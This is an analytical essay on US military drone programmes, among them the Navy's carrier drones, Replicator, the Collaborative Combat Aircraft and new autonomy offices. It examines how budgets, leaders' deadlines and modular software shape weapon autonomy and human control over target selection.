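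In *Innovation Lost* (2016), Monte Turner and Douglas Wickert, two Air Force students at the National Defense University, estimated that an orbit would take two aircraft, which left $75 million for each, less than the price of crewed aircraft with comparable stealth. The Navy also cut the weapons load from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000. Another key performance parameter required at least 14 hours in the air without refuelling, so that a drone could stay up while the carrier's deck was closed each day. Robert Martinage, a former Navy under-secretary, told Congress that 14 hours "necessarily results in sacrificing survivability" as well as weapons and room for growth. Together, the cost and endurance figures left little chance of a stealthy bomber, although the documents did not prohibit one.

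Many in Congress wanted the stealthy bomber back. In the defence act for fiscal 2016, Congress gave UCLASS more than twice the funding the Navy had requested and directed the Navy to develop an aircraft that could penetrate defended airspace. The argument helped delay the main contract by about three years, to fiscal 2017. The contract was never awarded, and in February 2016 the Pentagon's budget proposal replaced UCLASS with a drone that would refuel crewed fighters, later named the MQ-25.

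The Navy planned to have the tanker ready for operations in 2024 and now aims for 2027, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Navy Wants 1,000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets*. On 14 September 2026 it awarded Boeing $562 million for the first production lot, as Giangreco (2026) reported in *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract*. The money covers three aircraft and some parts for later ones, according to Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). Two months later, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that the Navy was preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for the first time, although sailors had already practised moving an earlier demonstrator around a carrier's deck. The Navy had started paying for production before it had the results of tests at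 sea.

Meanwhile, the Navy has returned to the idea it gave up. On 31 August 2026 it asked firms how they would build a carrier-based drone that could carry four weapons of up to 2,500 pounds each and operate in highly contested airspace. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone ...*, call the request a tacit admission that the Navy still wants what the X-47B was meant to provide. The target price is about $30 million per aircraft, twice the figure officials gave in 2024. The first prototype would have to fly within two years of a contract.

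### What reversed the requirement

The Navy changed its requirement substantially in 2012 and again in 2016, despite having spent $1.4 billion on the demonstrator, so the requirement was not locked in.

Officials mainly cited money to explain the 2012 change. Dyke Weatherington, who oversaw uncrewed aircraft at the Pentagon, attributed the weaker strike capability to "fiscal realities". Turner and Wickert quote the Pentagon's view that "we can't afford to start programs that we can't finish", which is a sensible rule for avoiding sunk costs. The Navy expected the tanker to cost about $1 billion less to develop than UCLASS, though its two estimates covered slightly different periods.

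Money does not fully explain why the Navy chose the tanker, because Congress had offered it more funding for a stealthy strike aircraft. Turner and Wickert therefore attribute the choice to the Navy's preferences. A drone that attacked defended targets would have competed with crewed fighters for their most prized mission, whereas a tanker helps those fighters fly further. The Navy planned to buy more crewed fighters in the same budget. But one year of extra funding would not have paid for a whole programme, and the Navy had reason to doubt that the money would continue.

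Turner and Wickert rule out a technical reason for the switch because they say the X-47B had proved the technology. But an unnamed Pentagon official told Aerospace America that strike missions would need extensive advances in autonomous flight and machine learning, which the Navy could not get within its budget and schedule. The official was probably closer to the truth. The X-47B had shown that a drone could land on a carrier and take on fuel, but this is little evidence that it could find the right target in defended airspace. Trevithick writes that the reasons for the switch are still not entirely clear.

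None of these accounts mentions evidence about how often the drone might attack the wrong target, and such evidence could hardly have existed before anyone had built the weapon. The official's doubts about machine learning come closest, but they were about whether the Navy could deliver the capability in time, not whether it would be safe. The history of UCLASS shows that budgets and a service's preferences can overturn a requirement, but it does not show whether a bad safety result could have done so against the Navy's wishes.

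The timing also made this reversal easier than most. UCLASS had not yet reached Milestone A, the decision to start maturing the technology before formal development. Four firms had done preliminary designs under contracts worth $15 million each. Even at that stage, GAO warned in 2015 that the Navy might have to repeat the whole preliminary design if it restored the strike mission, a larger payload or the ability to fly in defended airspace. An aircraft's shape limits how much fuel and how many weapons it can carry and affects how visible it is to radar, and an upgrade cannot easily change that. Several experts therefore rejected the Navy's plan to field a modest drone first and make it more capable later.

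The reversal also caused delay. In 2016 Admiral Gary Roughead, a former head of the Navy who by then sat on Northrop Grumman's board, pointed out that a new aircraft takes eight to ten years to develop, so choosing the tanker first would push the strike aircraft back by that long. Ten years later, the Navy is asking for prototypes.

The Navy's new drone must work with the control system that the Navy is installing on its carriers for the MQ-25, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones* (2026). This is a small example of increasing returns. The Navy has already paid for control rooms and trained people to use them, so a drone that works with them has an advantage. Here the advantage may favour human control, because the control rooms give people a place on the ship from which to command the next drone.

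### A change of mission is not a change in autonomy

All the roles in the table specify what the drone would do and where, but not who would choose its targets. The X-47B could land by itself, but it might still have needed an officer to approve every bomb. A surveillance drone that never dropped a bomb might have flown whole missions without instructions.

The 2012 rewrite may have reduced the pressure to automate the choice of targets, since a radio link is more likely to survive in undefended airspace. If so, that was a side effect of a decision about cost. The rewrite was also supposed to be temporary. In 2014 the Navy Secretary, Ray Mabus, still described the end state as an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in a contested environment. The change to a tanker went further. The aircraft would still fly autonomously, but it would carry no weapons, so the question that matters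 most for safety, whether to automate the choice of targets, no longer arose.

Newdick and Rogoway report that the Navy wants software that can support its new drone from launch to recovery, both alone and in groups. They conclude that the drone will not depend on continuous supervision from a crewed aircraft. In an earlier request, in July 2026, the Navy asked firms separately about "flight autonomy", such as taxiing and joining the landing pattern, and "mission autonomy", such as evading threats and accepting new tasks. Those examples do not include selecting targets. An officer aboard the carrier could select targets, even for a drone attacking 1,000 nautical miles away, as long as the link held. If the Navy later requires the drone to attack moving targets after the link has failed, the software will have to select them.

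## What leaders' announcements do to a programme

A leadership signal is a public commitment by which a senior official shows a programme what the leadership wants without specifying it. It can take the form of a deadline, a quantity, a budget or a new organisation. For example, a minister who wants the anti-drone gun sooner may achieve more by announcing that a thousand guns will guard the country's bases within two years than by changing its requirement.

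An order makes a named person answerable. In a memo from the Department of Defense (2025), Hegseth directed the Army Secretary to field uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026. But engineers could not build to that order as they could to a requirement, because a division might comply with a few unarmed surveillance drones or with hundreds of armed ones. The memo can be both an order to the officials it names and a signal to everyone else who reads it.

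### How a promise can shape a design

A short deadline rules out anything that will not be ready in time, so it favours existing designs, whatever their degree of autonomy. Suppose a console that lets a sergeant pick out a cluster of drones would take three years to develop, while a gun with a crude automatic mode is already on sale. An air force with two years will buy the gun. If the only gun on sale is one that soldiers aim by hand, the same deadline rules out automation.

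A minister who announces how many guns a programme will buy can create a derived requirement for automation without mentioning it, because the number of soldiers available to operate them is limited. If each gun needs three soldiers, a thousand guns need 3,000 on every shift. If the air force can spare only 1,000, each gun gets one, and the designers have to automate the work of the other two.

To keep the promise, officials must also find money for a thousand guns, either by taking it from something else or by asking for more. The promise can discourage engineers from raising doubts, because asking for six more months of trials now puts it at risk. It can also make backing out embarrassing for the minister, who has staked a reputation on the guns.

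All this is inference from people's incentives. The best test of it is Replicator, a US drone initiative whose deadline has passed.

### What Replicator promised and delivered

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States would field "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose. According to the Department of Defense's report of a speech she gave the following week, the goal was to field "multiple thousands" in "multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline at the end of August 2025. The systems were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

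Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, explain in their insiders' history, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), that she announced the goal before anyone had chosen the drones. Nearly two months after the announcement, the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation opened a hearing by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work.

Before the launch, a small team tested the two-year deadline by checking whether the department was already paying for drones that would be mature enough by then. Its analysis shaped the phrase "multiple thousands". The team also looked at funding, oversight and publicity. Hicks and Sherman do not mention any estimate of how often the drones might attack the wrong target, which would have been hard to make before anyone had chosen the drones.

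The deadline affected which drones could qualify. Confirming a military need and choosing equipment to meet it normally takes one to two years. Replicator's staff had from late September to December 2023, so they ran the steps in parallel and settled questions on joint calls instead of passing memos between offices. They also built on promising work already under way, as Hicks recalled in a 2024 speech. Regional commands offered systems they had tried in pilot projects. One of the first choices was the Switchblade 600, a flying munition already on the market.

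Funding also shifted, though slowly. The initiative was to cost about $1 billion over two years. Officials looked for the first year's share in accounts that were behind on their spending, and Hicks assured a worried congressman that none would come from long-range missiles. For the second group of systems, approved in mid-2024, whoever proposed a drone had to find the money for it, but Hicks exempted the software that lets different drones communicate and work together. The exemption gave this software an advantage over other purchases, although the Defense Innovation Unit also paid for the first stage of most competitions.

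The evidence is mixed on whether a public announcement silences doubt. Hicks kept the plan quiet until the launch because she had seen officials weaken other leaders' ideas, and the announcement was meant to leave "no going back". This supports the idea that leaders use publicity to make opposition harder. But at the first meeting after the launch, some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not threaten other plans. Company executives complained anonymously to a reporter that December. None of these objections, as Hicks and Sherman describe them, was about safety.

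According to publicly reported numbers, Replicator had delivered far fewer drones by the deadline than Hicks had promised. T.S. Allen, who directed its first phase until June 2025, told a panel that August that troops had received "hundreds" and that thousands more were on contract (transcript in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025). Drones on contract do not count towards the goal if "field" means what it does in the directive on autonomous weapons. Other current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) a similar figure for deliveries. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), and Allen's figure may leave out deliveries in the last weeks before the deadline. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they do not know whether the department met the goal.

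Missing the target does not seem to have had serious consequences for anyone. Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* that Allen considered the mission accomplished. Supporters told The Washington Times that the real aim had been to change how the department buys weapons. The work passed to a new group under Special Operations Command, and Hicks had been out of office for seven months. A leader can escape a public promise if its wording is loose, the count is secret, or a successor inherits the deadline. This case therefore gives little support to the idea that an announcement binds the person who makes it.

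### Did the deadline change how autonomous the drones were?

No public document records that a shortage of time led the Pentagon to let a Replicator drone choose its own targets. The Pentagon has named only some of the systems, so such a decision could exist in secret. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that in November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous weapon.

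The deadline may even have limited autonomy at first. Software that can search for a target and decide to attack it takes years to develop and test, whereas a drone already on sale can reach troops within months. The first group of purchases fits this explanation, but the public record does not include the alternatives officials rejected.

The rest of the announcement had the opposite effect. Hicks wanted systems that would keep working "even if bandwidth is limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied", as The War Zone quoted her. A drone that lost contact could satisfy this either by following a planned route home or by continuing to hunt for a target.

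The second group of purchases went further in this direction. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the department picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. An official said the focus would be on letting systems collaborate "to create lethal effects" against changing threats. Officials were already considering that focus in February 2024, three months before the first Replicator drones reached troops, so experience with those drones cannot have prompted it. Collaboration makes it easier to add software that selects targets, though it does not require such software.

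Replicator thus committed the department to buying more autonomy without deciding how much. Its critics and supporters could both be right, since the number of drones fell short of the target but demand for software to coordinate them continued after the deadline.

Congress also acted before the results were in. On 4 July 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, President Trump signed a budget act that Senator Roger Wicker said included $16 billion for getting new technology to troops faster, including drones, counter-drone equipment, cheap munitions and AI. One line provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the act put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of equipment Replicator had bought, four to eight times the initiative's original cost. They also cite an analysis finding that the act doubled the Defense Innovation Unit's flexible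 funding to $2 billion.

### The signals of 2025 and 2026

Hegseth has issued more signals than Hicks did, and has attached more orders to them. In a memo of 10 July 2025, he promised "small UAS domain dominance by the end of 2027" (UAS is the military's term for drones). According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*, he also told the services to "modify or delete" policies that overregulated the testing, buying and fielding of drones, and to identify existing programmes whose requirements uncrewed systems could meet better.

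The second instruction connects the signal directly to requirements by prompting a service to reconsider whether a weapon needs a crew. It does not require the service to give up human selection of targets. "Dominance" could in principle come from remotely piloted drones, the kind mostly used in Ukraine.

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered seven software projects, each with a single accountable leader, a first demonstration to users within six months, and monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). The department's cost-assessment director is to review the funding of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomous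 systems, which gives commanders a reason to include them even if the exercise doesn't need them.

Another of the seven projects, Swarm Forge, shows how staff can turn a broad aim into a specific degree of autonomy. Hegseth described its purpose as finding, testing and scaling "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities", but did not say how much the machines should do alone. The department's AI office, which oversees the projects, then asked firms for swarms that needed little operator input, even when destroying targets. This is the clearest public example of a signal preceding a request for more autonomy, but the office may have wanted such swarms anyway.

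### What delay costs a reviewer

Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system does what people intend, but officials also use it for agreement between offices. On either reading, he was telling staff that he preferred imperfect alignment to moving too slowly.

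Under the strategy, staff must remove "blockers" to rapid experiments and fielding in areas that include testing and certification. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. An official who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. In another memo, dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth told those who review and approve counter-drone equipment to treat delays as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

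If a safety reviewer asks for three more months of trials because the gun might fire on helicopters, the delay will appear in the next progress report under the reviewer's name. If the trials prevent an accident, nobody will know which helicopter they saved. If the reviewer approves the gun without them and it shoots down a helicopter, the accident may happen years later, under another commander, and have several causes, so even a conscientious reviewer may start to ask for less evidence.

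The memos are good evidence that officials have stronger reasons to avoid delay, but they do not show that any reviewer has kept quiet about a danger, and no public case establishes that one has. Some of the changes could speed up reviews without weakening them. The September memo makes the counter-drone task force a central store for technical data and hazard assessments, so a base buying a gun that another base has already studied can build on the earlier work.

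### One manager and a new command

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a single post to manage most smaller uncrewed weapons. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager power over nearly every stage of procurement. The manager refines requirements, makes milestone decisions, directs budget changes, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and decides when a weapon is ready for mass production. The portfolio includes small and medium drones, robotic ground vehicles, most uncrewed boats, and software for autonomy and swarming, but not existing major programmes.

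These powers could reduce lock-in. If trials showed that a drone's software attacked the wrong vehicles, the manager could, subject to law, change the requirement, pay for a repair and halt fielding. Patriot's evaluators had no comparable authority over training. But the manager, who is best placed to stop an unsafe weapon, is also responsible for delivering it quickly. Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager has to report progress to the deputy secretary every month, and can contribute to the performance evaluations of staff on loan from other offices.

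On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a more permanent body, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" and combine buying drones with using them in operations. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Each military department is also introducing specialist careers in autonomous systems.

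The team's memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability, when the command can begin its work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team must discuss the proposed powers with Congress by 31 December 2026 and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if none is passed.

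A command dedicated to autonomous weapons creates supporters that a speech cannot, because officers who have built careers on these weapons have a reason to defend the budget for them after the secretary who made the announcement has gone. It is not yet known whether this will also make particular weapons harder to correct. The new specialists might instead be the first to notice a fault, since they will know the equipment better than soldiers who operate it between other jobs.

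The command's name does not fix how autonomous its weapons must be. Its approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and remotely piloted drones could satisfy much of that. The October 2027 date applies to the organisation, not to any weapon. Pressure to design more autonomous drones would come later, if the command had to operate more drones than it had pilots.

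### Why leaders send them

Senior officials often set public goals because the services have resisted useful weapons. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted far more Predator and Reaper drones for surveillance. He later wrote that it had been hard to persuade Air Force leaders that these aircraft belonged in their future.

The same happened with the MRAP, a truck built to withstand roadside bombs. Gates says no senior official, civilian or military, supported a crash programme to buy thousands of them, but he ordered it anyway. Hicks and Sherman cite a later defence secretary's figure that casualties were about 75% lower among troops in MRAPs than among those in Humvees, the lighter vehicles that MRAPs replaced. More soldiers would have died if Gates had waited for his staff to agree.

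Rivals' production adds urgency, since Hegseth wrote in the June 2026 memo that America's adversaries produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. An air force that spends two extra years testing its gun is exposed to enemy drones during that time, and the resulting deaths should be weighed against the risk that the gun hits helicopters.

The MRAP is a strong argument for pressure from the top, but a weaker one for hurrying autonomous weapons. It was a truck that used proven technology and did not select targets, and testers could learn most of what mattered by setting off explosives underneath it. Its programme manager also thought that most programmes could not repeat its circumstances, which included steady backing from the top and an almost unlimited budget.

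### Why they often fail

Many announcements never fix a design. Senior backing did not save the Navy's carrier drone, for example. In October 2023 the defence analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the acquisition system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited circumstances, outside the normal budgeting rules. Congress then passed the fiscal 2024 budget almost six months late and never passed a regular one for fiscal 2025, although it later provided money through the July 2025 act.

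Leaders also leave before their deadlines. Hicks and Sherman write that most reforms fizzle out, partly because officials seldom stay for even one full programme cycle. They recommend close supervision after the launch. Hicks received weekly updates on Replicator and met the other senior officials every quarter, but the publicly reported numbers still fell short of the target.

Almost three years after Replicator's launch and a year after his own drone memo, Hegseth wrote that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale", which suggests that the announcements had achieved less than he hoped. A force that struggles to field drones is less likely to be stuck with thousands of unsafe ones. But an announcement can produce fewer drones than planned and still leave contracts, software and offices behind, as Replicator's did.

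### Promises of human control

Officials also send signals in favour of human control. In 2023 they insisted that people would always be in control, although experts told the Associated Press that faster computers and communication between machines would reduce people to supervisors. Hicks said in December 2024 that Replicator would "speed the scaling of responsible autonomy" (Department of Defense, 2024). Hegseth said "it has to be both" when asked whether the military should give troops AI or replace them with autonomous systems (GovCIO, *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*). According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 names controllability as a requirement for military AI.

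A programme manager can comply with most leaders' statements about human control by keeping someone at the console. These statements seldom come with a number, a date or a person who must report on progress, while the drive for speed has all three. A deadline was also set for contract wording that permits "any lawful use" and so limits human control less strictly. Hegseth gave his procurement chief 180 days to add it to contracts for AI services, and restrictions on use were later at issue in the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

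Leaders could signal support for human control just as concretely. The minister who promised a thousand guns could also promise that none would enter service until ordinary crews, tested on a mock console, had stopped at least 19 of 20 mistaken shots at friendly helicopters. Engineers would then have a reason to improve the display early, and a tester who reported that crews had stopped only 12 would be helping the minister keep that promise.

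## Whether updatable software keeps the choice open

An air force can change a weapon's software long after delivery. If the anti-drone gun turned out to fire on helicopters, an update could require the sergeant's consent before any gun fired, and a later update could remove that requirement after successful trials. Patriot's Weapon Safe modification was a correction of this kind. The possibility of such updates is a serious objection to the third premise. If a weapon's autonomy depends on its software, requirements and contracts fix only the hardware, and officials can wait for the evidence before deciding how much the weapon does alone.

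The US Air Force is trying this approach on a large scale with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. It has separate contracts for the aircraft and for the software that carries out their missions.

### Separating the software from the aircraft

In a modular design, parts connect through fixed interfaces, so engineers can replace one part without redesigning the others. For these drones, the interface is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard. The U.S. Air Force's slide briefing *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy, which the aircraft's maker supplies, performs the basic functions of flying. Mission autonomy handles tactics and the mission as a whole. If a fighter pilot ordered a drone to patrol an area,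 mission autonomy would plan the patrol, and flight autonomy would turn that plan into movements of the throttle and control surfaces.

Replacing a module can be quick. Colonel John Dayton, who worked on the architecture, said that changing the operator's interface once took four months but now takes under five hours in the laboratory (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). Moving mission software to a new type of aircraft still takes weeks, a manager at the software firm Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*). The same article describes a February 2026 demonstration in which a drone began a flight under Shield AI's program, Hivemind, and switched in the air to Lattice, a program by the drone's maker, Anduril.

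Both programs completed the same test points, so the flight showed that the Air Force could change suppliers, but not that it could change how much the drone decided for itself. Officials promote the architecture mainly as a way to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one firm. An air force could avoid that dependence and still be stuck with a high degree of autonomy if every supplier's program left the pilot equally little to do.

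Separating mission software from flight software protects the drone better than it protects other people. The Air Force's slides list fewer effects on airworthiness as an advantage of this architecture, because new mission software need not change the software that keeps the drone flying. But a mission software update can still change which aircraft the drone identifies as targets.

### Two sets of contracts

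In January 2024, five firms won initial contracts to design the aircraft. That April, the Air Force chose two of them, General Atomics and Anduril, to build test aircraft. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, both first flew in 2025.

The software competition was more secret. Officials revealed in July 2024 that five companies were working on mission autonomy but would not name them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). On 12 February 2026 the Air Force confirmed that it was working with Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

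Collins told FlightGlobal (2026) that its program, Sidekick, first flew on the YFQ-42A that same day, though General Atomics announced that testing had begun earlier in the month. Sidekick controlled the aircraft for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February.

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the firm's president said the fault lay in a new high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy software, so the accident is not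 evidence against Sidekick or Hivemind.

Installing new software may take hours, but somebody first has to find the fault, write the repair and check it. General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities approved the change. The firm announced the return to flight on 21 May, just over six weeks after the crash.

Less than four weeks later, on 16 June, the Air Force announced contracts for the final development and production of both aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the contracts came four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 drones by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

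It also put six firms on a six-year contract for mission autonomy software and funded three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) for the first of two six-month competitions. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after committing to the aircraft.

### What had been tested by June

According to the public record, both aircraft had flown under mission software before the production awards, and the YFQ-44A had flown with a dummy AIM-120 air-to-air missile. An F-22 pilot had directed an older General Atomics drone as a stand-in for the new ones. In April the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the drones, had flown the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California without relying on engineers or test pilots.

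Several tests closer to combat came afterwards:

- In July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a live AIM-120 at a simulated target. At that point nobody had publicly seen a YFQ-42A carry even a dummy missile, wrote Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.
- In early October an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, as D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reported.
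- In November came the first flight of several of the drones in formation, using Hivemind to practise fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.
- By 2 December a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay, according to Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

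The Air Force therefore ordered both aircraft into production before either had publicly fired a missile or taken commands from a fighter pilot in the air. It may have done more testing in secret. Collins says much of its earlier work on Sidekick is classified, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) has no individual review of these drones.

Later successes do not remove the problem of timing, and they resolve only some of the questions. The July shot showed that the aircraft could carry out an order to launch. But the target was simulated, and the announcement mentions no friendly aircraft that could have been confused with it, so the test could reveal little about mistaken attacks. Turkey and Australia had both fired missiles from comparable drones at physical targets in December 2025, but those trials also mainly tested whether the weapon worked.

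### The case for buying early

The programme's defenders argue that it is better to take risks in development and testing than in operations. After the crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The prototype that crashed in the desert was uncrewed, so no pilot died, and engineers learned the cause. A slower programme might have found the same fault later, with more aircraft in service. Because there were two designs, the Air Force could continue with one while it grounded the other.

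Buying the aircraft first also leaves the choice of software, the more uncertain decision, until last. Engineers know much about how to test an airframe, but they need aircraft to learn how well pilots and mission software work together in flight. By summer 2027 the Air Force should have results from a year of competition between three firms. If the winner's software later disappoints, the service can buy a licence from any of the other five. It would have far less power to insist on a repair under a traditional contract, which ties the software to the aircraft's manufacturer.

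The payment terms support this argument. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the operators' needs and reflects their feedback, so a firm whose drone confuses or alarms pilots could lose money. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, has said that the Air Force must deploy the technology in a way that lets the human brain "stay wrapped around the decision space", which the pilots who will fly beside these drones also have reason to want.

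The first purchase is also about 15% of the planned fleet, and its initial mission is air-to-air combat, where civilians are usually easier to avoid than on a city street. Waiting would leave crewed fighters to do dangerous work that the drones are supposed to take on.

This is a good argument for buying some aircraft before the software is finished. At the end of 2026 the Air Force has not chosen the drones' main software program, so the charge that it has already fixed their behaviour is wrong. Whether the Air Force can reduce the drones' autonomy later depends on what it builds around them in the meantime.

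### Who decides to fire

In its announcement of the missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force made a clear public commitment that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White, whose responsibilities include managing the programme, said that the drones could carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

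These statements are compatible if the pilot selects the target and the drone carries out the rest of the attack. According to Anduril, in the July test the software received the target's track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired as instructed. Even if the drone also chose where to fire from and when, it would still be semi-autonomous under US policy.

Whether the pilot or the software chooses the target depends on what a pilot may enter as a parameter. "Attack that aircraft" leaves the choice with the pilot, while "Attack any enemy fighter that enters this area in the next fifteen minutes" would leave it to the software, even though a pilot gave the order. The Air Force's commitment seems to exclude the second kind of order, and nothing the Air Force has published suggests that it plans to allow one.

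Some software already includes this kind of choice. Swarmer, a company that supplies software to Ukrainian forces, offers several levels of autonomy, its chief executive told Inside Unmanned Systems for *The Autonomy Stack*. At one level, the drones attack targets from a set the user has approved in advance. At the highest, which nobody has yet deployed, the user would mark out an area and a type of target, such as trucks, and the drones would attack any that appeared within a specified time.

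A menu of autonomy levels is the best evidence for the objection that software keeps the choice open, because a commander could lower the level as easily as raise it. The menu also means that the commitment on weapons depends more on policy than on engineering. Once a drone can find, track and get into position to attack an aircraft, a fairly small update might let it do so without a named target.

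### What an update cannot change

Updated software still has to work with the drone's existing sensors. If they cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy at 50 km, an update that requires the pilot's consent before firing will show the pilot the same ambiguous track. The consent will be nominal, and only a better sensor or a rule against shooting at that distance will help.

Data links set a similar limit. The Air Force could program the drones to hold their fire whenever they lost contact with a person. Under heavy jamming, many of their missiles would then go unused, and commanders would be under pressure to relax the rule. A more robust link would need new equipment on the drones and probably on the fighters. According to Taylor, the F-22 is already receiving new computing equipment to work with the drones.

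The number of people is even harder to change with software. The Air Force arrived at its figure of 1,000 drones by assuming two for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The F-22 and F-35 each have one seat. Suppose a pilot can spare 20 seconds in each minute for the drones, and each decision takes 10 seconds. The pilot can then make one decision a minute for each of two drones. If an update required three decisions a minute for each drone, the pilot would need all 60 seconds and could not fly the fighter. Even one drone would take 30 seconds, more than the 20 the pilot can spare.

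The Air Force could give some of those decisions to people on the ground or in a larger aircraft, but it would have to train them and connect them reliably. Its slides list "reduced manpower" as something the architecture makes possible. If the service cuts posts to achieve this, it cannot restore them by updating the software.

Training and tactics take longer to change than software does. The Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use each program's strengths and make up for its weaknesses. *Coming Soon*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects changes in the mission software to affect how aircrew train. If pilots spend three years learning to send drones far ahead and attend to other things, an update that makes the drones wait for orders could leave both pilots and drones in the wrong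 place. Planned training is mostly virtual, which should make retraining cheaper, though the simulators would need changing too.

Where aircraft are based matters less to the choice of targets, but it affects how many people are available. The Air Force wants to spread its aircraft across many small sites to make them harder to attack. A plan that relied on autonomy to keep staffing low at those sites would be awkward to reverse.

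The division of work between pilots and software also becomes harder to change as the fleet grows. In September 2026 Air Force officials announced plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). An official at Air Combat Command also expects other aircraft, possibly including tankers, to use the architecture (Defense Daily, *Defense Watch*). Arthur's increasing returns apply here too, because reorganising that work would involve far more crews and war plans with 500 drones in ordinary squadrons than with 20 in an experimental unit.

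### Which way the updates go

The architecture doesn't favour more autonomy over less, but the programme's officials talk almost entirely about adding to what the software can do. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, compared the software to a student pilot and said that as confidence grew, "we'll start to add more and more capability". He said the eventual goal is software as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot. Helfrich described the first version as a "minimum viable product" that would keep improving. FlightGlobal also expects the drones' role to expand with later generations of aircraft.

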